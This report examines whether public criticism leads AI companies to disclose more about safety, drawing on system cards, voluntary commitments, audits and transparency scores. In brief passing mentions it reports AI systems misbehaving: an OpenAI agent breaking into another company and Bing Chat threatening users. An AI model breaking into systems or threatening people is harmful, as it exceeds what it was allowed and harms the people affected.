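# Does Reputational Pressure Change What AI Companies Disclose About Safety and Security?

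## What would show that public pressure changed a company's disclosure

Companies that build advanced AI systems decide much of what the public learns about the safety and security of those systems. Laws in the European Union and California now require some documents, but for years journalists, researchers, campaigners and the companies' own staff could do little to influence disclosure except criticize. They asked questions, wrote open letters, published scores and protested. Reputational pressure here means criticism or questioning that threatens a company's standing with staff, customers, investors or lawmakers but has no legal force. Whether it works is hard to establish because companies publish things for many reasons and seldom say which one led to a particular disclosure.

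A small case from 2025 shows the difficulty. In early February, OpenAI gave subscribers to its $200-a-month plan a tool called deep research, which searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI did not publish a system card with it. (A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a safety report on a model's testing and risks that a developer publishes with a release.) Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said he was sad about the omission. The blog post *We're in Deep Research*, which quoted him, called the release contrary to the spirit of promises that companies had made to governments. A petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, followed. OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February.

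OpenAI published the card after critics asked for it, but the most likely explanation is that it came out when OpenAI had planned to publish it. The critics complained in their petition that OpenAI had promised the card only for when it extended access to its cheaper Plus plan. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, noted on 25 February that Plus subscribers were getting the tool that day. On the page that introduces its *Deep research system card*, OpenAI wrote that it had taken time before the wider release to do more testing, and did not mention critics. Criticism may still have made the card longer or more careful, but we can't tell from the dates.

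Besides a planned release, a government request, a coming law or a competitor's move may explain a disclosure. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the UK government said in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* that it had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies. In September 2026 OpenAI began regular public reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, starting with six cases. As background to the announcement, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (Varghese) described the scrutiny that followed a break-in by an OpenAI agent at another company, and a proposal on slowing AI development that the head of Anthropic, a rival developer, had made days before. Members of Congress had also introduced bills to limit AI research. Any of these, or all of them together, could have led to the reports.

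### Four tests

The later sections put the same four questions to each case.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check. The demand has to come before the disclosure, and the company should not already have scheduled the disclosure. A short gap between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because safety reports take time to write. If one appears two days after a reporter's question, the company had probably written most of it already, and the question can at most have sped up its release.

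A company's statement that it acted because of criticism is also evidence that pressure worked. This evidence is strongest when the admission is embarrassing, and weaker when the company gains by looking responsive. Silence about critics, as with deep research, is only weak evidence that they had no influence, since few companies like to admit that they gave in to pressure.

It is harder to find a comparison group, ideally similar companies that nobody criticised, and see whether they disclosed just as much. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) shows why one is needed. The study matched public records of AI incidents to companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and measured the share of incidents whose type of risk the company had disclosed neither before the event nor in its next filing. That share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in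 the first half of 2026. A campaign for disclosure in those years could appear to have caused the fall. But the companies began to disclose many types of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests to the researchers that a common shock affected them all.

There are so few leading AI developers that good comparison groups barely exist. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and for only nine at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Comparing these developers with American companies, which face a more insistent press, wouldn't isolate the effect of public pressure, because the two groups also differ in their laws and markets. SemiAnalysis also gave no matching American figure.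 Even a comparison between well-matched companies would be flawed, because rivals see the same coverage, and criticism of one company may change what the others do.

The last test is whether the change persists. If pressure has changed a company's habits, the company should publish the same kind of document with its next release before anyone asks. The deep research case seems to fail this test. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a "frontier" model, as Fortune (2025) reported.

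### What the documents contain, and what companies promised

A full safety report covers the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking; the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the model to find its failures; and the safeguards in place. It may also name outside evaluators. There is no common format. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent reports from five developers and found the most extensive safety testing in OpenAI's report on GPT-5, while Meta's documentation for Llama 4 emphasized topics such as environmental footprint and fine-tuning. Across 100 model cards, technical categories of information were present more than 90% of the time, but safety-critical ones were often present less than half the time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a 17-page model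 card with eight pages on severe risks and half a page on external evaluations, and a 22-page technical report with nothing on safety evaluations.

Unlike a safety report, a safety framework is a policy that a company writes in advance, setting out which capabilities would trigger which safeguards. It centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add protections or hold the model back. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published frameworks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), METR found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The wording can be noncommittal. In one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), findings from outside evaluators "should also be incorporated"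 into the company's assessment "when available". An outsider learns most by reading the framework and the safety report together, because the framework gives the threshold and the report gives the test result to compare with it.

Two sets of voluntary commitments bear on publication, and critics appeal to them constantly, so their wording matters. Seven companies signed the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) in July 2023. Under the sixth of its eight commitments they promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

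- the safety evaluations conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it is responsible to disclose them;
- significant limitations in performance that affect appropriate use;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for deployment.

In the July text, "within scope" covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, so a company a step behind the leader owed no report. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which eight more companies signed that September, changed the bar to the signatory's own most advanced model. Neither text defines "significant" or sets a deadline for reports. A card published three weeks after the product therefore doesn't break the letter of the commitments, which is perhaps why critics of deep research wrote of their spirit. The companies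 intended the pledges to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the pledges and that only the sixth committed companies to publish relevant information. On the researchers' own scoring of public evidence, the average signatory reached 53%. The researchers recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making commitments like these, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

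The second set dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, lists 16 organisations, including xAI, which had not signed the White House pledges. They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also promised to be public about how they carry out their safety commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", which each company judges for itself. Finally, they promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks, so a company that involves no outsiders has to say so to keep the promise.

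The Seoul deadline, rather than public pressure, could explain much of the disclosure. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of those announcements to 2025, the year of the French summit. If a critic demanded a framework in January 2025 and the company published one in February, the timing is weak evidence that the demand caused the publication.

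### Five responses, and withdrawal

"The company responded" can mean many different things, so the later sections sort responses into five kinds. The scale is original to this report, and other people might reasonably divide the responses differently.

- No answer.
- A statement, such as a spokesperson's remark to Fortune (2025) that Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming".
- A document, whatever its quality. That same Google report counts, although Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an expert who found it "meager".
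- A document with detail that an outsider can check: the names of evaluators who can confirm their part, or a test described well enough for somebody else to repeat it.
- A practice change, meaning that the company does something differently, whatever it publishes.

The step from a document to a checkable one matters most for the public. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, base their advice to the state on "trust but verify", and an outsider can't verify a bare list of assurances. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar range for reviews by outside evaluators working within a company. At one end, the public learns nothing. Further along, the evaluators publish only that the review took place, its purpose and its dates, which would count as a statement on the scale above. Further still, they publish a summary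 of their findings, the access they had and the limits of their work. This summary omits the detailed evidence, but someone other than the company vouches for it.

A company can change its practices without disclosing anything. Microsoft patched Bing Chat after it threatened users in February 2023, but according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the company never published a report on what had happened. A company can also publish a safety document and carry on as before. Practice changes are also the hardest of the five to attribute. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of Meta, which shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Both bad publicity and the financial cost of the settlement pushed Meta in that direction.

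A company can withdraw a false claim or withdraw a promise, and the two have nearly opposite effects. In September 2026 Anthropic published a safety report that corrected an earlier one, so readers knew more than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this "not a common document". Earlier in 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and removed an unconditional pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* describes. Readers could see from the new policy what the company was promising, but it was promising less. Critics who complain that a company is breaking a commitment risk prompting it to delete the commitment, since that also ends the breach.

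It also matters whether the company announces the change. The Seoul signatories agreed to publicly explain any change in their approach and the reasons for it. The White House text has no such clause. In 2025 Anthropic removed several of the White House pledges from its website, apparently without announcing it, and a watchdog group called the Midas Project noticed, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. One of Anthropic's founders then said that the company still intended to honour them, which counts as a statement on the scale above.

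### How a bad reputation costs a company something

Pressure without legal force works only if someone the company needs might act on it. Researchers with rare skills can leave or decline to join, customers can buy from a rival, investors can sell or demand a better price, and lawmakers can legally require what critics ask for. There is little evidence on how strongly these forms of pressure affect AI developers, especially through recruitment and customers. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, describes senior researchers resigning, an increasingly negative public view of the companies and several bills in Congress to halt or limit AI research, none of which had become law. This shows that these forms of pressure exist, but not that they led any company to publish anything.

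Companies registered with the SEC must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues found that for 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and attacks), companies' filings covered the type of risk involved. The same was true for only 2% of incidents that harmed society at large, such as disinformation. They interpret this to mean that companies disclose a harm once it threatens to cost them money, but this is an inference, because they observed disclosures and not costs. Their sample also leaves out companies that are not registered with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If the researchers' interpretation is right, criticism should change disclosure most when it points to a financial loss that would matter to the company.

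Concern for reputation can also lead companies to disclose less. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may withhold stress test results that reveal weak safeguards, to avoid embarrassment. In May 2025, after Anthropic reported unflattering behaviour by its model Claude Opus 4, Fortune raised the concern that other companies might see the backlash and publish less. Critics who attack a company for what it admits, but ignore competitors that stay silent, give companies a reason to disclose less.

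### The questions nobody remembers

The public record can greatly overstate how often pressure works, because successful campaigns are more likely to be written up than failed ones. A reporter whose question goes unanswered usually has no story, and no archive collects ignored emails. Suppose critics make 100 demands and companies meet ten of them. If nine in ten successes leave a public trace but only one in ten failures does, the record will contain nine successes and nine failures. Pressure will seem to work half the time, when the true rate is one in ten.

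Base rates are scarce, and the closest available comes from Allmendinger and colleagues. They started from incidents and then looked for a response, which avoids selecting cases by their outcome. Of 1,901 incidents, 23 (about 1%) led the company to revise its filings in a way that referred to the particular product or harm, and companies themselves reported 33 (1.7%). These figures are weak evidence of how often a company answers a journalist, because an incident is not a demand and a securities filing is a cautious legal document. They do suggest that companies normally respond to bad news with silence. The count of incidents is also incomplete, because the incident databases depend on media coverage.

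The record can also understate the effect of pressure. If a company publishes a thorough report to avoid criticism, there is no demand on record, and the disclosure looks spontaneous. Nobody knows how common this is. The cases in the following sections are mostly ones that somebody thought worth recording, so they can show that pressure sometimes works and how, but not how often.

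## Measured precedents: face-analysis audits, software flaws and mine safety records

The effect of publicity on companies is easier to measure in fields where someone was already collecting data. Researchers have measured it for face-analysis software, security flaws in ordinary software and mine safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite the face-analysis and mine studies as evidence that making failures visible can push companies to reduce risks. That is a fair reading, but the studies in all three fields measured whether companies fixed problems that somebody else, or a law, had made public. They leave open whether criticism also gets a company to publish more about itself.

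### The Gender Shades audit

In the spring of 2017, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. The companies sold these programs to developers, who built them into their own products. None of the companies reported in its documentation how well its program did on any existing test of the task, so buyers had no accuracy figures.

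The researchers needed new photographs because existing collections mostly showed people with lighter skin (80% in one US government benchmark). They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist graded each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers counted the top three grades as darker. Error rates would probably have been higher on everyday photographs, because in official portraits the subjects face the camera in decent light.

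They chose Microsoft and IBM for their market share. They included the third program, Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier work suggested that face recognition works better on people from the places where its makers are based. All three programs had error rates of 0.8% or less on lighter-skinned men, but were wrong between a fifth and a third of the time on darker-skinned women.

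Buolamwini and Gebru released the results in stages, much as security researchers do with software flaws. The companies received the paper on 19 December 2017 with company names removed. The New York Times covered the study, with names, on 9 February 2018, and a conference presentation followed two weeks later. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company. The error rates for darker-skinned women were as follows.

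| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

The last column isn't enough to show whether companies that faced the pressure improved more than companies that didn't, because nobody tested Amazon's program in 2017. The test set has about 270 darker-skinned women. IBM's program mislabelled roughly 94 of them in 2017 and 46 in 2018, an improvement of 48 faces. To work out how much of that the audit caused, we would subtract whatever improvement Amazon made over the same period without being named. Amazon's program mislabelled about 85 in 2018. If it had also mislabelled 85 in 2017, we would attribute all 48 faces to the audit, but if it had mislabelled 133, we would attribute none.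 Raji and Buolamwini accept that they can't say how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

There are other reasons not to treat this as a controlled trial. Nobody randomly assigned companies to the two groups, and the unnamed companies weren't free of pressure. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had already responded to the audit in public, and Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was attacking it for that. Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm at the time of the first audit, so Microsoft may have heard about the problem through channels that other companies lacked. Buolamwini co-wrote both the first audit and the follow-up, so she was assessing the effect of her own work. Although the researchers hadn't shared the photographs with any company, their paper described the set well enough for a company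 to build a close copy and tune its program to that copy.

The companies' statements are better evidence than the comparison with Amazon. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades, a study that had embarrassed them, when they announced their improved programs.

IBM was the quickest, releasing a new version 66 days after the December notice and one day before the conference presentation. It had probably started work before any newspaper named it, so the prospect of publicity may have mattered more than the publicity itself. Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors together adds to the pressure, because none of them wants to be the one that failed to respond. The one-day gap between Microsoft and Face++ fits that idea, though it could easily be a coincidence.

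The public replies varied a good deal:

- IBM and Microsoft both put the errors down to the data on which they had trained their programs, and Microsoft also talked about hiring a more diverse staff.
- The founder of Kairos wrote an article about his personal stake in the problem as a minority founder.
- Amazon, answering the ACLU rather than this audit, argued against outlawing a technology because some people might abuse it.
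- Megvii said little that the researchers could find, but they had looked only at English-language sources.

IBM also published its own result from a replica of the audit. It reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. The rates differed largely because IBM counted only the faces its program labelled with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every face it labelled. IBM's figure wasn't necessarily false, but a reader who saw it alone would have thought the error rate for this group was about a fifth of what the auditors found. Outsiders could catch the discrepancy because IBM sold access to the program, so they could run the test themselves.

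The improvements were real but narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white faces. IBM tried to collect more varied training data, but it used Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to this. In June 2020, during the US protests for racial equality, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. By then critics were asking whether anyone should sell these systems to the police, and a lower error rate did not settle that question. The audit, which the ACLU and members of Congress had cited,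 contributed to the argument, but the protests are a more obvious cause of the timing.

### Whether publishing a software flaw speeds up the repair

Software vendors have faced public criticism of their security for much longer than AI developers have. Someone who finds a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit) can tell the vendor privately and wait for a patch, or publish it. Publishing warns users but also alerts attackers, and security specialists have argued for years about whether it does more good than harm. The answer depends largely on whether vendors patch faster once a flaw is public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tried to measure this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*.

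The study combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of flaws to vendors and later publishes them. SecurityFocus was a website that also published flaws, including many that CERT/CC had not handled.

The researchers took the usual approach of estimating the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if it hasn't already, and how much publication raises that chance after accounting for severity and other differences. Comparing average repair times for public and private flaws could easily have shown the effect in the wrong direction. Vendors patch severe flaws faster, and people may be more careful about publicizing them, so private flaws could get quick repairs for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Some flaws also still have no patch when the data end, and leaving them out would make vendors look quicker than they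 are.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. When a flaw was published immediately, the patch came almost 29 days sooner. As a hypothetical example of how these figures can both hold, suppose a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, so the average wait is 50 days. A 137% increase raises the daily chance to about 4.7% and shortens the average wait by 29 days, to 21.

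This is a large effect, but reputation is only part of it. Once a flaw is public, attackers can use it, which puts the vendor's customers in more danger. The vendor would have this reason to hurry even if its reputation didn't suffer, and the estimate can't separate the two motives. A company that has failed to publish a safety report faces no comparable urgency, so we should expect criticism of a missing report to work more slowly, if at all.

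Vendors were also slower to deal with flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and gave them useful technical analysis. If they are right, it can matter who raises a problem and how well they document it, as well as whether it is public. But CERT/CC may simply have taken on the more important flaws, which could also explain the pattern.

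### Mine safety records that were already public

When a company discloses something, it usually releases new information and draws more attention at the same time. The mine study is valuable because the information was already public, so it helps isolate the effect of the added attention.

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A senator from the state had a section on mine safety added to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform bill then before Congress. The section required any mine owner registered with the SEC to disclose serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in its financial reports. If inspectors issued an imminent danger order, which is more serious than an ordinary citation, a US company had to file a separate notice within four business days.

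The federal mine safety regulator had posted the same records on its website since 2000. Inspection results typically appeared there within a day, sooner than in any financial filing. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, saw that they could therefore isolate the effect of visibility. If safety improved after the law, it couldn't be because the filings had revealed violations the public couldn't have found before.

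The study compared how mines belonging to the 151 SEC-registered owners changed after the law with how mines changed if their owners were not registered and so had no new duty. Subtracting one change from the other removes anything that affected all mines equally, such as better equipment or a general tightening of inspections. Nobody could do this for IBM and Amazon. Relative to the other mines, those with registered owners had 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, at a cost equal to about 0.9% of revenue. This cost makes the result more believable, since a company that had only tidied up its paperwork wouldn't have lost output.

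The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law, as they had from 2000 to the middle of 2010. But public anger after the disaster may have fallen mainly on large listed companies, and the anger rather than the filings may have made them improve. To test this, the researchers looked at 2006, when fatal accidents led to a different safety law that covered every mine. The two groups responded alike that time, so registered owners don't seem to be generally more sensitive to disasters. The number of minor citations at their mines also did not rise. This suggests that inspectors were not protecting registered owners by writing up serious violations as minor ones, which owners did not have to report.

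The pressure most likely came from investors. When a company filed a notice of an imminent danger order, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, or about $4 million for a company worth $1 billion. The median fall was half that. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in quarters with such notices, and funds that advertised socially responsible investing reduced theirs the most. These reactions were stronger when a citation appeared in a filing as well as on the regulator's website. The website was already public, but apparently few investors looked at it, and it ranked about 54,500th in traffic among American websites.

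The study doesn't fully separate the effect of visibility from the effect of new information. The website listed violations by mine, so compiling the record of a company that owned several took some work. The filings gave the total under the parent company's name. Managers also had to prepare the filings, and some may have looked closely at their own safety record for the first time. The study can't distinguish the effect of outsiders seeing the record from the effect of managers seeing it.

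The law compelled these disclosures, so the study doesn't show that criticism makes companies disclose. But this section of the law didn't require companies to make their mines safer, and they did so anyway once their safety records appeared where people would see them. Of the three studies, this one gives the best reason to think that exposure alone can change what a company does. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), has the same design.

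### A standard measure and a named firm

In all three fields, critics could compare companies by name using the same measure, which the companies did not produce themselves. Auditors ran the face tests, vulnerability databases recorded the dates, and government inspectors wrote the citations.

In AI safety, it is fairly easy to identify the companies involved, because only a few build the most capable models and journalists know who they are. Assigning responsibility is harder after an incident, because one company may have built the system and another may have deployed it, and both may be partly responsible.

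AI safety disclosure does much worse on measures, because each developer largely chooses its own tests and decides how to score them. IBM's two error rates show how much such choices can change a result, even on a task as simple as labelling portraits. A developer's result on, say, whether a model helps with biological weapons is harder for an outsider to check than IBM's was for its auditors. The developer may have good reason to keep the test questions secret, and it may have tested a version of the model without the public version's safeguards.

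Counting harms would avoid some of this, as it does for mines, but no inspectorate visits AI companies and records what went wrong. Companies' securities filings are not a substitute, because in half of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues examined, the filings did not mention the type of risk involved.

For every AI company, critics can measure whether a safety report exists, when it came out and which topics it covers. The public transparency scores that began in 2023 rely heavily on these facts. This is risky because companies tend to improve what critics measure. The makers of face-analysis software, for example, fixed the labelling of men and women while large disparities remained in software for matching faces. Similarly, if critics measure whether a safety report exists, an AI company can satisfy them by publishing one.

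## Public scores for transparency and safety, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several groups have tried to create a common measure of AI disclosure, which had been lacking. They score what companies publish against a fixed list of criteria and rank the companies by name. Researchers based mainly at Stanford University launched one of the first of these scores, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023. (A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT-4, that developers can adapt to many uses.) The index is the best of these scores for studying the effect of pressure, because in 2024 the researchers recorded which information each company was releasing for the first time.

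### How the Transparency Index awards points

The index has 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators. In the first two editions, 32 covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 covered the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 35 covered its distribution and use. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it has published enough about its flagship model. Many indicators have little to do with safety, such as those on carbon emissions and the wages of the people who produce training data. A company could therefore raise its score a good deal without revealing anything about dangerous capabilities.

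Companies get points only for explicit disclosure, so one that plainly trains its models on its own hardware gets no point for hardware ownership until it says so in writing. The marking is lenient in other ways. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain that they usually round half-points up, and that a company can earn a point by stating openly that it does not share something. Two researchers mark every indicator separately and discuss the ones they disagree on, which was about 15% of them in the first two editions.

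Companies can contest their scores before publication. In 2023 they had two weeks to do so. In 2024 the process took several weeks of emails and video calls, and companies could release more information to raise their scores. The published ranking is therefore partly the result of private bargaining. In the 2025 edition, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each at this stage, and their scores rose by almost 10 points on average.

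### What lay behind 37, 58 and 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers did not measure the same thing each year, so the rise and fall does not by itself show that companies disclosed more and then less.

The indicators stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, but the companies and the way of gathering evidence changed. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for information themselves. In 2024 they asked 19 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and 14 did. During this process, the 14 companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, or 233 items in total. This added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44, and accounted for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise from 2023. The rest could reflect the change of companies, newer models, or documents that the researchers missed the first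 time.

The researchers requested specific facts and companies published them within months, which is unusually good evidence that asking companies for information gets them to disclose it. It is harder to tell whether the 2023 public ranking contributed. The eight companies scored in the first edition averaged only one point more than the six newcomers, and we would expect a bigger gap if a poor public score had been the main reason for disclosing. Companies seem to have disclosed mostly because they were asked and expected their scores to be published.

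I don't put much weight on that comparison, though. The newcomers had seen the first ranking too. Three of the six newcomers also released their models' weights openly, compared with three of the other eight companies, and companies that do so tend to score higher. All 14 chose to take part, while Cohere and Inflection, which the researchers had scored in 2023, declined. Some companies said they took part because their customers had asked about transparency, which suggests that pressure from buyers also mattered.

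Relatively little of the new information concerned safety. The largest share was about data labour, mostly because several companies clarified that they didn't use any. Of the 14 companies, 12 described their model's risks, but only five had published an evaluation of unintentional harms such as bias, and only four had published one of deliberate misuse. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50 points and published the first model card for its Jurassic-2 model. OpenAI gained one point for explaining that it had withdrawn its AI-text detector because it was inaccurate, and so had no way to detect text from GPT-4.

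*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged from the previous edition, derived 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. It also applied stricter standards. Previously a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven submitted reports. For six others, the researchers compiled reports from public sources with help from an AI agent, and these scored about half as much on average as the reports that companies wrote themselves. The drop from 58 to 41 is therefore a poor measure of how much less companies were disclosing.

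It is more useful to follow individual companies.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |

(In places Wan and colleagues give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but the overall average fits the figures in the table.)

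Harder indicators may explain the small declines, but they can't explain why the gap between IBM and Meta grew from four points in 2024 to 64 a year later. Both companies were scored on the same new indicators, and both wrote their own reports. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because the company did not submit a report in 2025. Anthropic did not submit one either, though it discussed its scores at length with the researchers.

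The strongest evidence of a decline is that companies stopped publishing particular facts. In 2024 OpenAI described how it used reviewers and automated systems to catch people misusing its models, and how it warned or banned them. Its system card for o3, the model scored in 2025, contains much less about this. Meta listed the kinds of harmful content it tried to restrict in Llama 2, but published no equivalent list for Llama 4. AI21 Labs first disclosed its training emissions during the 2024 exercise, but the change did not persist. A year later it gave no figure for its new model and wrote instead that its computing providers had sustainability programmes.

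Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025. Apple, Nvidia, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI also declined in 2025, and Stability AI, an earlier participant, did not reply. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses, although the three highest scorers all do. The researchers left these companies out of the ranking, so Microsoft avoided a bad score by declining. Anthropic and xAI could not do this, because the researchers considered them too important to omit. Companies that expect to be left out if they decline therefore have a reason to do so.

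### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues used a similar method to score companies on their White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They counted only documents the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

The average of 53% hides a wide spread, from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The researchers looked for published information on cybersecurity for the weights, on a programme to detect insider threats, and on limits to who can reach the weights.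 Eleven companies had nothing that counted, and none had all three. The average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the results it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

A zero here means only that the researchers found no public document showing that the company guarded its weights. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company might guard its weights well but keep quiet to avoid helping attackers. Some signatories also barely develop models of their own, so they may have had little to guard.

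Earning a point does not prove good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse there. The best result, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but companies that generated neither received those points automatically. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their study measures how much evidence of compliance a company has published. This is a reasonable measure, but a low score could mean that the company broke a promise or that it kept the promise and never mentioned it.

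According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had already asked the seven original signatories directly, on the first anniversary of the pledges, what they had done, and six replied. That is a high response rate, but a company has good reason to answer when asked how it has kept its promises.

The best evidence that the Transparency Index made companies disclose something about security also concerns model weights. In the 2025 edition, eight of 13 companies had published their measures against theft or leaks of the weights, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. That figure isn't comparable with the five of 16 companies that had earned any points for weight security from Wang and colleagues, because only six companies appear in both studies. Four of the six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) already had at least one point,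 so only IBM and Meta could have gone from a zero to disclosing measures. Most of the other companies with a zero, such as Adobe and Palantir, weren't in the index.

Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose the level of detail the researchers ask for with little or no loss of security. If they are right, that detail is worth demanding. But outsiders may be unable to check a description that is too general to help a thief.

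### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then grade each company from A to F in each area. Readers can see the evidence, but they can't recompute the grades because the experts choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

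The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

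These grades are easier to compare over time than the Transparency Index scores, because 35 of the 37 indicators also appeared in the previous edition. The two new ones cover how companies respond to serious incidents and how they govern military use of their models. Over the half-year, one company improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. This is evidence against the idea that public grades steadily push companies to improve, though the grades might still have slowed the decline.

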